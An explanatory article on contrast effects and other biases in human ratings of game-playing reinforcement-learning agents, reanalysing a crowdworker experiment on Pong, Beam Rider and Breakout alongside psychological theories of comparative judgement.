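# Do people underrate game-playing AI agents? Contrast effects and other biases in human feedback

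## What does it mean to underrate a game-playing agent?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in some task. Researchers often study agents that play video games. Some of these agents learn from people, who watch them play and judge how well they did. A training program then adjusts the agent to earn better judgements. If people rate a decent performance too low, the agent may unlearn something it was doing right.

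In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) to rate a moderately good agent at an Atari game. The workers rated it lower when they had just watched a better agent and higher when they had just watched a worse one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, meaning that a judgment shifts away from whatever came before it.

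Whether this means people underrate game-playing agents depends on what "underrate" means. The word has at least three meanings here, and a rating can be too low in one sense but fair in the others.

### Learning Pong from the score

Pong is a table tennis video game from 1972. Each side has a paddle that slides up and down the screen, a side scores when the ball gets past the other paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. In the version researchers use, described on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the agent controls the right paddle and plays against a built-in computer opponent.

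The agent receives the screen image many times a second and picks a move each time, following a rule called its policy. Teaching slides from the University of Colorado present a policy as a probability for each move, such as 70% up and 30% down in a given position. After every move the agent receives a number, the reward. In Pong the reward is nearly always 0, but it is +1 when the ball passes the opponent and −1 when the agent misses.

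Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that change a policy so that it collects more reward. The agent starts by trying things more or less at random. When a run of moves ends in a won point, training makes those moves a little likelier in similar positions, and when it ends in a lost point, a little less likely. The quantity to maximise is a sum over the future,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a standard setting for Atari games, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won at once. So a move that brings no immediate reward can still be a good move, if it sets up a point.

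Random play loses almost every point in this game. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists its average score as −20.7, where −21 means losing every point, compared with 14.6 for an average human.

### Why ask people at all?

Training a Pong agent doesn't require human feedback, because the game produces a score automatically and instantly. Human feedback is useful because most tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Anyone can recognise a clean table, but it is hard to write a formula that measures cleanliness from a robot's sensor readings, and a formula that is only roughly right can reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

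Games are useful for studying such tasks because researchers can hide the score during training and use it afterwards to measure what the agents learned. Christiano and colleagues did this with seven Atari games, blacking out the score area and training agents on people's judgements alone. On most of the games, about 5,500 human judgements worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of judgements computed from the hidden score. The researchers also taught agents behaviour for which no score existed. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of human time, and an agent in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them.

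### From an opinion to a training signal

People can teach an agent by showing it what to do or by telling it how well it is doing. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) calls these instructive and evaluative feedback. Only evaluative feedback can be too low, and it comes in several forms.

The most direct form of feedback is praise or punishment for single actions. A person watches the agent play and presses one button for "good" and another for "bad", and the program uses each press as a reward of +1 or −1. Ramesh and colleagues note that some systems use the press to estimate how much reward an action brings in the long run, while others treat it as the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average in that situation. The same action can score differently under the two interpretations. A plain return of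 the ball is better than what a beginner usually manages, so it has a positive advantage for a beginner and perhaps none for an expert.

A person can also watch a whole episode, such as one game of Pong, and rate it on a scale. An agent may need thousands of hours of play, which is too much for people to rate, so researchers usually train a second program, called a reward model, on a sample of human judgements. The reward model predicts a reward for any piece of play, and the agent learns from those predictions.

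*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes one way to build such a model from ratings and reports tests of the method on simulated robots. Suppose a rater calls three episodes neutral, good and bad, which the program stores as 1, 2 and 0. The reward model predicts a total reward for each episode and ranks the totals. If it ranks them 0, 2 and 1, it has put the neutral episode below the bad one. The error is the average squared gap between ranks and ratings, here (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

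The form that Christiano and colleagues used is the comparison. A person sees two clips of play, each between one and two seconds long, and picks the one in which better things happen, or calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell". Here too the reward model predicts a total reward for each clip, R₁ and R₂, and training assumes that the person prefers clip 1 with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If the predicted total rewards for the two clips are 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks the first clip. If people keep picking the second clip, training raises the predicted reward for what happens in it.

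A comparison doesn't record how good either clip is. As Kharyal and colleagues point out, a person who sees two clips of dreadful play can at most call them equal and has no way to mark both as bad. Likewise, nobody can underrate both clips, only pick the wrong one. Underrating is therefore mainly a concern for ratings and praise.

Why not use comparisons for everything, then? Christiano and colleagues did prefer them, because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Kharyal and colleagues cite later work in which ratings took people less mental effort. (Both could be true, since an easy judgement need not be a consistent one.)

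The two forms are also harder to separate than they seem. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) class a rating of one performance as absolute feedback and a choice between two as relative. But they acknowledge that when a person watches one performance after another, all the feedback could count as relative to what came earlier. They set this possibility aside to keep their classification clean, but it is the one that matters here.

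### Too low compared with what?

Suppose a rater gives a Pong agent a 3 on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). To compare this rating with the game score, we need a rule that converts points into ratings. A simple rule is to divide the range of possible margins, from −21 to +21, into five equal bands. A 21–15 win is a margin of +6, which falls in the fourth band and earns a 4. An 18–21 loss is a margin of −3, which earns a 3. The table below uses invented numbers, and the rater gives the agent a 3 in every row.

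| Agent's result | Rating by the score | Other people's average for the same play | Same rater's mark for an equally good human | The 3 is too low against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won 21–15 | 4 | 3.0 | 3 | the score |
| Lost 18–21 | 3 | 3.8 | 3 | other people |
| Lost 18–21 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 | a human player |

In the top row, all the raters rate too low, so they agree with one another but are all wrong when judged against the score. In the middle row, one rater is severe, but equally so toward agents and humans. In the bottom row, the raters share a prejudice against machines, which comparing their ratings with each other would not reveal. But the human's 4 in that row is higher than the score warrants, so one could equally say that the raters overrate people.

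The score is in a way the least reliable of these standards, though it looks the most solid, because the rating depends so much on the rule used to convert it. Five equal bands are easy to compute, but there is no special reason to use them. An average human wins at Pong by 14.6 points, so someone who takes "average" to mean "as good as an average person" should give the 21–15 winner less than a 3. By that standard, the rating in the top row is generous rather than stingy.

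Comparing how people rank agents with how the score ranks them is safer, because it needs no conversion. The two rankings sometimes differ. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) reports a user study in which fifteen people played against several kinds of agent, including one that followed hand-written rules and one trained by plain reinforcement learning. The rule-following agent beat human teams in 13.3% of 90 episodes and the trained one in 1.1%, yet participants rated the rule-following agent lowest on every quality, including skill. The sample was small, and the agents' ratings differed by at most 0.8 points on any quality. Even a firm result of this kind would not show whether people had underrated one agent or overrated the other.

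A further difficulty is that a person whose rating departs from the score may have noticed something the score misses. When Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate simulated robots, the raters often gave different marks to movements that earned similar programmed reward. The researchers took this as a sign of preferences that the programmed reward did not capture, though inconsistent rating would look much the same. Christiano and colleagues' experiment with the game Enduro is a clearer case. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, whether or not the agent got past, and the agent that learned from them scored higher than the agent trained on the score itself.

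Ramesh and colleagues picked their clips by game score, so a competent agent in their study is a high-scoring one. But when they write that people "underrate" an agent, they mean that people rate it lower than a control group did, without having first watched a better or worse agent. This standard avoids the conversion problem, and the result would stand even if the control group's ratings had been much too harsh or much too kind, judged by the score.

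To test whether people would rate an equally good human higher, a researcher has to keep the performance the same and change only whether it is credited to a human or an AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes a large literature that does this with art, music and headlines. In a typical result, from *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated images lower on skill and other qualities when a randomly assigned label credited the images to AI. All the clips in the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues showed agents, so it doesn't test whether people would have rated a human player higher.

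### Random error and bias

Suppose an agent deserves a 3 by whichever standard one has chosen. Five people rate it 2, 4, 3, 4 and 2. Most of them are wrong, but their errors cancel out and the average is 3. Scattered errors like these are called random error, or noise, and their effect on the average shrinks towards zero as more ratings come in. Another five people rate the agent 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2, for an average of 2.2. Errors that lean one way like this are called bias. Adding more raters with the same bias would not correct the average, but it would make the average look more trustworthy.

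In a survey of 141 papers on human feedback, Metz and colleagues list precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities. Lindner and El-Assady observe that most training methods treat people as noisy but unbiased, an assumption they call plainly wrong. The method of Christiano and colleagues is an example. Its formula for comparisons assigns a higher probability to mistakes when two clips are close in quality, and the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Neither assumption accounts for a person whose mistakes tend to go in one direction.

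Some biases are fairly harmless. Suppose one agent deserves a 3 and another deserves a 4. A rater who takes a point off every score gives them a 2 and a 3, which keeps them in the right order, so a reward model that learns from the order of the ratings is unaffected. But a rater who is swayed by the previous clip can reverse the order. The weaker agent might get a 4 because it follows a terrible one, and the stronger agent might get a 3 because it follows a superb one. If every rater sees the clips in that sequence, collecting more ratings will not correct the order.

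## Why would a rating depend on the agent seen before?

Labels such as "average" and "good" mean little until a rater has something to compare with. *Relativity in Social Cognition* (Unkelbach, Alves and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on comparison, gives the example of a runner who looks fast in a pedestrian zone but slow in a race. Someone who has never watched a program play Pong has few performances to compare with, so they will probably use the clip they saw a minute ago.

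Psychologists' two best-known formulas for such comparisons both predict contrast. But people sometimes do the opposite and rate a decent performance higher after a good one. Psychologists call this assimilation, meaning that a judgement shifts towards whatever came before it.

### Judging against an average

The psychologist Harry Helson set out adaptation-level theory in *Adaptation-level as a basis for a quantitative theory of frames of reference* (1948). On this theory, a person carries around an average of everything they have experienced of a certain kind. This average is the adaptation level, and the person judges each new thing by how far it lies above or below it. In its simplest form,

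judgement = neutral point + k × (score − average of past scores)

where k is a positive number that sets how strongly the person reacts to a given gap.

An agent that scores 50 is 40 points above a person's average if the only other game they have watched ended with a score of 10, but 50 points below it if that game ended with a score of 100. If the person has already watched ten games with an average score of 50, one more game with a score of 100 raises their average to only 54.5, so the agent looks slightly worse than average. The theory therefore predicts a large contrast effect in newcomers and a small one in people who have watched a lot of play.

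For the same reason, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) expected little immediate contrast effect among people who vote on chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, they found that voters' standards rose over many months, but voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model.

### Range and rank

An average leaves out a lot. Two school classes can have the same average mark, and yet a mark of 60 might beat nearly everyone in one class and only half of the other. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, which he developed from 1963 onwards, takes account of this. It combines two habits that people seem to have when they use a rating scale. They give equal parts of the scale to equal parts of the range between the worst and the best thing they have in mind, and they also try to use every part of the scale equally often. The rating is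 a compromise between the two. In the form that Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*, use, with the symbols simplified, it is

rating = a × [w × F + (1 − w) × R] + b.

R is the range value, which runs from 0 for the worst performance the rater has in mind to 1 for the best. F is the frequency value, the share of the other performances that were worse. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much rank counts, and a and b convert the result to the rating scale. For a scale from 1 to 5, a is 4 and b is 1.

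Suppose a rater is about to judge the agent that scores 50. The rater has a rough idea of hopeless play (a score of 0) and perfect play (100), and counts each as one performance. Suppose also that range and rank have equal weight, so w is 0.5.

| Agent seen just before | Scores the rater has in mind | Range value R | Frequency value F | Predicted rating of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 50, 100 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 3.0 |
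| Scored 10 | 0, 10, 50, 100 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 3.3 |
| Scored 100 | 0, 50, 100, 100 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2.7 |

The agent is always halfway along the range, but its rank changes. It beats two of the three other performances when it follows the weak agent and only one when it follows the strong agent. This difference in rank changes its rating by about two thirds of a point.

The range can also change. Someone who assumed that 60 was about the best possible score would place a 50 near the top, with a range value of 0.83. After watching an agent score 100, they would have to widen the range, and the value of a 50 would drop to 0.5. So seeing a superb agent should lower the next rating most among people who did not know such play was possible.

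Mellers and Birnbaum tested the theory on 160 students at the University of Illinois, who rated the performance of imaginary pupils from 1 to 9 based on their exam marks. Some students saw a class in which most pupils had done badly, and others saw one in which most had done well. Both classes included the same 40 pairs of marks, which the students rated higher in the weak class.

Adaptation-level theory predicts that too, but it also implies that a change of class shifts all the ratings by the same linear rule, which did not happen. In the weak class, a given difference between two low marks changed the rating more than the same difference between two high marks, and in the strong class the reverse was true. A difference mattered more where many classmates had similar marks, as you would expect if people care about rank.

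The analysis also suggested that the students' impressions of the marks were nearly the same in both classes, and that only the way they turned an impression into a number had changed. If agents are like exam marks in this respect, two raters may see a decent agent's play the same way, even if one gives it a 2 after watching a superb agent and the other gives it a 3. Both would still prefer it to a worse agent in a direct comparison. However, a video of a paddle chasing a ball leaves more room for different impressions than an exam mark, which is a number on a page. The students also saw a whole class's marks in random order, so the experiment shows the influence of everything a person has seen, rather than of the last thing they saw.

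### When a good performance raises the next rating

Under both formulas, watching an excellent agent can only lower the rating of a decent one, but judgements sometimes go the other way. To explain this, Mussweiler (2003), in *Comparison processes in social judgment*, proposed that the direction depends on whether a person looks for similarities or differences. In his selective accessibility model, people first make a quick overall check of whether two things are alike. If they seem alike, people look for further similarities, which are then fresh in their minds when they choose a rating, and this pulls the rating towards the earlier one. If they seem different, people look for further differences, which pushes the rating away.

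Suppose two raters watch a superb Pong agent and then a decent one. The rater who thinks of the agents as similar may notice that the second also gets to the ball early and returns difficult shots, while the rater who thinks of them as different may notice the easy balls it misses. Both could be right about what they saw and still rate the second agent differently.

Unkelbach and colleagues describe another model, by Bless and Schwarz, with similar predictions. In this model, the effect of the first thing depends on whether information about it becomes part of a person's picture of the second. A rater who believes that two clips show the same agent on a good day and a bad day would presumably carry over some of the good impression, but would be more likely to judge the second clip against the first if they thought the clips showed rival agents.

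Both models imply that small differences lead to assimilation and large ones to contrast. Barker and Imhoff tested this in 2021, in experiments that Unkelbach and colleagues summarise. Participants judged a neutral computer-generated face shown next to a second face. In one experiment, with 85 participants, the second face ranged from very introverted to very extraverted in 81 steps. When the second face was within about one standard deviation (a measure of spread) of neutral, judgements of the neutral face moved towards it, but they moved away when it was much more extreme.

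The shifts were tiny, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the turning point was not stable. For trustworthiness, even the most extreme faces produced no outright contrast. For dominance, the first experiment found no clear assimilation, though the expected pattern appeared when the researchers changed the question's wording.

Contrast seems to be much more common than assimilation when all kinds of comparison are taken together. A 2018 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Gerber and colleagues found mostly contrast and little sign of assimilation. Unkelbach and colleagues object that it ignored how extreme the comparisons were. Researchers tend to choose starkly different examples so that it is obvious which is better, which would make contrast look more common than it is.

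The objection is reasonable, but it also exposes a weakness of the similarity account. Whenever an experiment fails to find the expected effect, a defender can reply that the examples were too similar or too different. Unkelbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend testing many levels of difference at once, as Barker and Imhoff did, so that the shape of the whole curve can disprove the theory.

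### Essays, gymnasts and divers

Some early experiments on essay marking closely resemble a crowdworker watching two agents. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which college students marked the same mediocre essays after either good essays or poor ones. The mediocre essays got significantly higher marks after the poor ones. Several similar experiments also found a contrast effect. Their raters were mostly untrained and marked only a few essays each.

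Professional markers seem to behave differently. In a 2011 study of a large standardised test, Attali found that they gave essays marks closer to the ones they had just given, and that this effect, called assimilation, was weaker after a longer gap. Zhao and colleagues also found assimilation in 146,727 marks that 88 raters gave to English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer distributed the essays at random, so good essays did not arrive in clusters.

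The researchers counted how many of a rater's previous nine marks were high, meaning 16 or more out of 20. The next essay got about 1.8 points more if all nine were high than if none were, but nine high marks in a row were very rare. In a more typical comparison, an essay got about 0.6 points more, or 13% of a standard deviation, when four of the previous nine marks were high rather than one. This doesn't necessarily mean that raters compared the essays. A rater who became more generous for an hour would also give a run of high marks followed by another high mark.

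Professional raters do not always assimilate either. Zhao and colleagues mention a study of the United States medical licensing exam that used a similar method and found a contrast effect.

The evidence from sport is weaker than it first appears. In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) examined gymnastics scores from the 2004 Olympics. They found assimilation: a gymnast who followed a high scorer tended to score higher. According to Zhao and colleagues, the correlation between successive scores was 0.31 after allowing for the order of appearance. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and is positive when high scores tend to follow high scores.)

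But the order of the gymnasts was not random. *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) notes that coaches often send out their best performer last because judges tend to avoid extreme marks early in a sequence. If good gymnasts perform near each other, high scores will follow high scores even when the judges are fair. Adjusting for the order of appearance may not remove all of this pattern.

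*Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2020) avoided the problem by using only finals in which the gymnasts drew lots for their places in the performance order. Its data cover 1,434 routines from 2009 to 2017. When the previous gymnast had scored one standard deviation higher, the next one scored 0.013 standard deviations lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The sample was large enough to detect an effect far smaller than the one in the 2004 data.

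Damisch and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments, which avoid the problem of order. As Kramer (2017) explains in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, they varied how similar two athletes seemed, for instance by giving them the same or different nationalities. Participants' ratings of the second athlete moved toward the first when the two seemed similar and away from the first when they did not. These results support Mussweiler's account much better than the Olympic scores do.

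Kramer's own study covers 3,872 scores from the synchronised diving finals of the 2012 and 2016 Olympics. Eight pairs dive in each round, and eleven judges score every dive. A computer draws the order of the pairs at random before the first round, and the order stays the same in later rounds. Kramer compared each score with the same judge's score for the previous dive.

Across all rounds combined, the correlations were positive, at up to 0.29. But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower on them, so high scores cluster together regardless of how the judges behave. Within single rounds, the correlations were between −0.19 and −0.36 in six of the eight events, and about zero in the two women's events in 2016. Kramer concluded that the judges showed contrast effects, and described most of them as medium-sized in an article on Medical Xpress (2017).

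This conclusion has a problem, because even unbiased judges would produce a negative correlation here. Each pair dives only once per round. After the best pair has dived, all the remaining pairs are worse, so a high score tends to come before a lower one. For eight dives in random order, the expected correlation is −1/7 (about −0.14). The average over Kramer's eight events is −0.21, which is not much further from zero.

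The number of scores also makes the results look more certain than they are. If a strong pair happens to dive between two weak ones, it does so in every round and in front of all eleven judges, so a single chance placement in the diving order can produce dozens of negative correlations. The diving scores are therefore compatible with some contrast effect, but they are poor evidence for it.

They also show how flexible the similarity account can be. Kramer had predicted assimilation, partly because synchronised divers look alike and try to move identically. When the correlations were negative, he suggested that judging synchronisation might instead make judges look for differences. Both explanations are plausible, but a theory that can explain either result after the fact gains little support from the one observed.

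Ramesh and colleagues cite several more studies as examples of contrast. Hartzmark and Shue found that investors are more impressed by a company's earnings news if the previous day's news was bad, and less impressed if it was good. Bhargava and Fisman found contrast in speed dating, and other researchers have found it when crowdworkers label items in batches. But two of the listed studies, one by Damisch and colleagues and one of student essays, found assimilation in real scores, so the evidence for contrast is less uniform than the list suggests.

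### What should happen when people rate agents?

The size of the gap between the agents probably matters most. Ramesh and colleagues first showed people an agent that earned either about a tenth of the top score or all of it, then one that earned about half. Both formulas and the similarity account predict contrast when agents are this far apart, and Ramesh and colleagues found it. Much like the students who marked mediocre essays, the raters also had little training and only two performances to judge.

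An agent in training usually improves a little at a time, so two clips in a row may show nearly the same level of play, and the rater knows that they come from the same agent. Mussweiler's model predicts assimilation here, if there is any effect at all. Range-frequency theory still predicts a little contrast, because even a slightly better performance lowers the next one's rank by one place. Researchers could test these predictions by varying the first agent's skill in many small steps, as Barker and Imhoff did with faces. If only large gaps in skill produce contrast, raters who switch between beginners and experts should show much more of it than raters who follow one slowly improving agent.

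Zhao and colleagues suggest that assimilation is more likely when raters are sure of their judgements, or too tired or unmotivated to compare carefully. Someone rating their 300th clip of the day might be that tired or unmotivated. Instructions to look for mistakes might instead encourage contrast by drawing attention to differences, as Kramer suspects they do in diving.

Both formulas predict that experience weakens contrast. Suppose the rater in the table remembers ten earlier games, five worse than the agent that scores 50 and five better. That agent then beats six of eleven other performances if the rater watches one more weak agent, and five of eleven if they watch one more strong agent. If the range stays the same, the two predicted ratings differ by less than 0.2 points, compared with about 0.7 for the newcomer.

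The best direct evidence on experience comes from the Chinese exam, where the influence of earlier marks was about 7% weaker for each additional time a rater had worked on a similar exam. Seven of the 88 raters showed no clear influence. But the influence in this exam was assimilation rather than contrast, so the result shows that experience can make people less dependent on what they have just seen, not that it reduces contrast in particular. Experience does not seem to eliminate contrast, since Ramesh and colleagues report that Hartzmark and Shue found it even among experienced investors.

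Experience of a game and experience of rating may also have different effects. An experienced Pong player who has never rated anything already knows how good and how bad play can be, so seeing one superb agent should not change their sense of that range much, though they may still be unsure what counts as a 3. A professional rater who is new to Pong is used to rating scales but doesn't know the range of play, and could be more easily impressed by the first expert agent they see.

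## What did the main crowdworker experiment do and find?

Psychologists had found contrast effects in the marking of essays and exam results. Ramesh and colleagues wanted to know whether contrast also distorts the feedback people give to learning agents. Their paper combines experiments on people with computer simulations of how biased ratings would harm training. It won the best student paper award at AAMAS, an international conference on autonomous agents (AAMAS, *Best Paper and Demonstration*, 2020).

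The experiments found a contrast effect in all three games the researchers tried. Seeing a better or worse agent first probably moved the rating of a moderate agent by about half a point on a five-point scale. Recalculating the statistics supports this main result but not several of the published p-values. Two follow-up findings also have weaker evidence than they seem to.

### How the experiment worked

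The researchers ran six studies, each with 150 US adults recruited through the crowdwork website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Nobody could take part twice. Participants earned $4.50 each, or about $11 an hour, so a session lasted roughly 25 minutes.

Three of the studies each used a different game: Pong, Beam Rider or Breakout. In Beam Rider the player steers a spaceship and shoots enemies, and in Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The researchers picked these three from six games common in earlier work on human feedback, after an informal pilot study of which games people found easy to understand. The other three studies were variations on Pong.

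The agents learned using advantage actor-critic, a method in which one part of the program chooses the moves and another estimates how well the game is going. The researchers recorded the agents at various points in training, with one complete game per clip. A weak agent scored about 10% of the best score that an advanced agent of this type can reach, a moderate agent 40% to 60%, and a strong agent 100%. The researchers do not explain how these percentages apply to Pong, where a beginner's score is negative. They used two clips for each skill level so that the results would not depend on a single recording. They also hid the game score, because people who train agents in real tasks often have no score to consult.

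Each study randomly split its workers into three groups, and every worker watched and rated two clips of game play. The low group saw a weak agent and then a moderate one, the high group saw a strong agent and then a moderate one, and the control group saw moderate play in both clips. The experiment measures the rating of the target video, which is the moderate clip that followed the weak or strong agent.

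Workers rated each clip as 1 (terrible), 2 (poor), 3 (average), 4 (good) or 5 (excellent). The researchers gave no guidance on what counts as average or good, since any guidance might have influenced the ratings. This also meant that workers could judge a clip against whatever they had just seen.

The researchers used the control group's rating of its first clip as the baseline. The control group had seen no other agent before giving that rating, while the low and high groups were rating their second clip. The baseline is therefore a clean measure of a first impression, but the groups differ in how many clips they had seen as well as in the skill of the first agent, which limits what the design can show.

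Before watching anything, the workers answered two questions about the task and the game, and the researchers excluded those who got them wrong. The reported group sizes add up to 104 people for the main Pong study, 115 for Beam Rider, 99 for Breakout and 340 for the three variations. The total is 658 of the original 900 workers, so the analysis leaves out more than a quarter of them.

Workers answered the questions before they saw the clips, so their group could not have influenced their answers. Losing that many people would be worrying if the clips had affected who dropped out, for example if bored workers in the low group had been more likely to fail the questions. If the filter explains all the missing workers, its main drawback was that it made the results less precise, because it left each group with between 31 and 41 people instead of about 50.

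### Did the workers notice the difference in skill?

If the workers thought the strong agent was no better than the moderate one, watching it would give them no reason to rate the next agent lower by contrast. Ramesh and colleagues therefore checked how each group had rated its first clip. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Game | Weak agent | Moderate agent | Strong agent |
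|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.94 (1.13) | 2.63 (0.94) | 4.50 (0.75) |
| Beam Rider | 2.12 (0.77) | 3.03 (0.80) | 3.68 (0.66) |
| Breakout | 1.16 (0.37) | 4.06 (0.75) | 4.50 (0.72) |

The averages are in the right order in every game, and the researchers report that all the differences are statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons per game. Recalculating from these averages and the group sizes gives the same result, although the difference between moderate and strong play in Breakout is only just significant.

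The gaps in ratings between skill levels were very uneven. In Breakout, the workers thought the weak agent was terrible and the other two were good. In Pong, they rated the weak and moderate agents fairly close together and the strong agent far higher. An agent with about half of the top score can therefore look slightly below average in one game and good in another.

### What happened to the moderate agent's rating?

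In all three games, the low group rated the target higher than the control group rated its first clip, and the high group rated it lower. Ramesh and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the ratings. This suits their scale because the step from "poor" to "average" may not be as big as the step from "good" to "excellent".

The test compares every rating in one group with every rating in the other. Suppose five people in a control group give ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and five people who have just seen a weak agent give ratings of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. That makes 25 pairs. In each pair, the group with the higher rating gets a point, and a tie gives each group half a point. The control group ends up with 9 points and the other group with 16. The test statistic, U, is the smaller total, 9.

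Peres (2025) explains in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* that dividing U by the number of pairs gives the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random person from one group gave a higher rating than a random person from the other, counting ties as half. In the example it is 9/25, or 0.36. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither group tended to rate higher.

In the Pong study, 32 people saw the weak agent first and 38 were in the control group, which makes 1,216 possible pairs of one person from each group. U was 418, or 34% of the pairs. So in a randomly chosen pair, there was a 34% chance that the person from the control group had given the higher rating, and a 66% chance that the person who saw the weak agent first had done so.

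The table gives the same calculation for every comparison with a control group. The last column is the chance that a pair of raters goes against the contrast effect, so lower numbers mean stronger contrast.

| Study | Agent seen first | People in that group and in control | U | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Worse | 32 and 38 | 418 | 0.34 |
| Pong | Better | 34 and 38 | 436 | 0.34 |
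| Beam Rider | Worse | 41 and 34 | 465 | 0.33 |
| Beam Rider | Better | 40 and 34 | 499 | 0.37 |
| Breakout | Worse | 31 and 36 | 343 | 0.31 |
| Breakout | Better | 32 and 36 | 411.5 | 0.36 |
| Pong, score visible | Worse | 41 and 37 | 405 | 0.27 |
| Pong, score visible | Better | 35 and 37 | 588 | 0.45 |
| Pong, target from 60% of training | Worse | 38 and 40 | 570 | 0.38 |
| Pong, target from 60% of training | Better | 34 and 40 | 494 | 0.36 |
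| Pong, target from 80% of training | Worse | 39 and 39 | 672.5 | 0.44 |
| Pong, target from 80% of training | Better | 37 and 39 | 644.5 | 0.45 |

The six results from the main studies lie between 0.31 and 0.37. Peres gives a common rule of thumb under which an effect is medium if one group wins at least 64% of the pairs and large if it wins at least 71%. Five of the six results count as medium, and the sixth, the effect of the better agent in Beam Rider, falls just short. Peres also warns that these labels may not match what matters in practice.

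If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped and as spread out as the control group's, the six results correspond to shifts of between 0.4 and 0.6 rating points. That is a little more than the 0.3 points in the worked example of range-frequency theory, which gave range and rank equal weight. A rater who relied more on rank would shift further, so the result is consistent with the theory, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

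The difference between the low and high groups matters just as much, because in practice one rater may have just seen a beginner and another an expert. Ramesh and colleagues don't report this comparison for the main studies, but for each game they do report a Kruskal–Wallis test of whether all three groups' ratings could have come from the same distribution. Combining its result with the values of U gives a good estimate of the difference. In each of the three games, the person who had seen the weak agent gave the target the higher rating in about 77% to 80% of pairs, which is a large effect by the same rule of thumb. This is also the fairest comparison available, since both groups rated the target second.

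### Did a bigger difference in skill produce more contrast?

A strong agent might lower people's ratings of the target more when it is much better than the target than when it is only slightly better. The main studies allow a rough test of this because the differences that people saw varied widely. The smallest and largest were both in Breakout, where the strong agent averaged only 0.44 points above the moderate agent and the weak agent averaged 2.90 points below it.

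The smallest difference in perceived skill went with a probability of superiority of 0.36, and the largest with 0.31. Across all six comparisons, bigger differences mostly went with stronger contrast. However, the six results span only 0.06, and with groups this small each has a standard error of about 0.07, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

A difference between agents more than six times as large increased the effect surprisingly little, if at all. This would make sense if people mainly notice that one agent is better than another, as they do when they judge by rank, and pay less attention to how much better it is.

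### What if people can see the score?

In an early trial, the researchers had noticed that people relied heavily on the game score when they could see it. They repeated the Pong study with the same clips, this time showing the score. This gives everyone the same objective standard, so one might expect it to weaken the contrast effect in both directions.

Showing the score didn't weaken the effect of the worse agent. The probability of superiority was 0.27, compared with 0.34 when the score was hidden. But the effect of the better agent nearly vanished, with a probability of 0.45. Ramesh and colleagues call this a "moderate effect", which overstates it, because a difference this small is quite likely to arise by chance.

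There is only weak evidence that a visible score protects an agent from being underrated. The better agent's effect was 0.34 with the score hidden and 0.45 with it visible, but two samples of this size would differ by that much about one time in five even if the score made no difference. The researchers also recruited workers separately for the two studies and randomised them only within each study.

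The comparison between the low and high groups gives a further reason for doubt. With the score visible, people who had seen the weak agent rated the target higher in 78% of pairs. This is about the same as the estimate for the main Pong study, so seeing the score did not bring the two groups closer. The control group's ratings fell closer to the high group's.

The control group may have become stricter because its members could see how far the moderate agent was from a convincing win, or it may have happened to contain more severe raters. Either way, people still judged the same play very differently depending on what they had seen first, even when they could see the score.

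### What if the target agent is nearly fully trained?

The two remaining studies changed the target. The main Pong study used an agent from 40% of the way through a training session, after 4 million steps. The researchers now tried agents from 60% and 80% of the way through. (These are percentages of training time rather than of the top score.)

At 60%, the results were much like those at 40%. At 80%, the contrast effect shrank to 0.44 after the worse agent and 0.45 after the better one, and the three groups did not differ significantly (Kruskal–Wallis test, p = 0.24). Ramesh and colleagues suggest that people could hardly tell the target from the strong agent at that level. They add that their method may have failed to detect an effect that was still there.

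Their explanation makes sense for the high group, because watching one agent gives no reason to mark down another that looks equally good. But the low group first saw a weak agent, which must have looked even worse next to a nearly finished agent than next to a mediocre one. If only the size of the difference mattered, the contrast effect should not have weakened in that group.

The rating scale may partly explain this result. The strong Pong agent received an average rating of 4.50 out of 5. If the 80% agent looked almost as good, many people in the control group would already have given it a 4 or a 5, and those who had just seen a weak agent could not go much higher. The labels may also have mattered, since "excellent" seems a natural description of an agent that hardly ever misses, whatever people saw before it.

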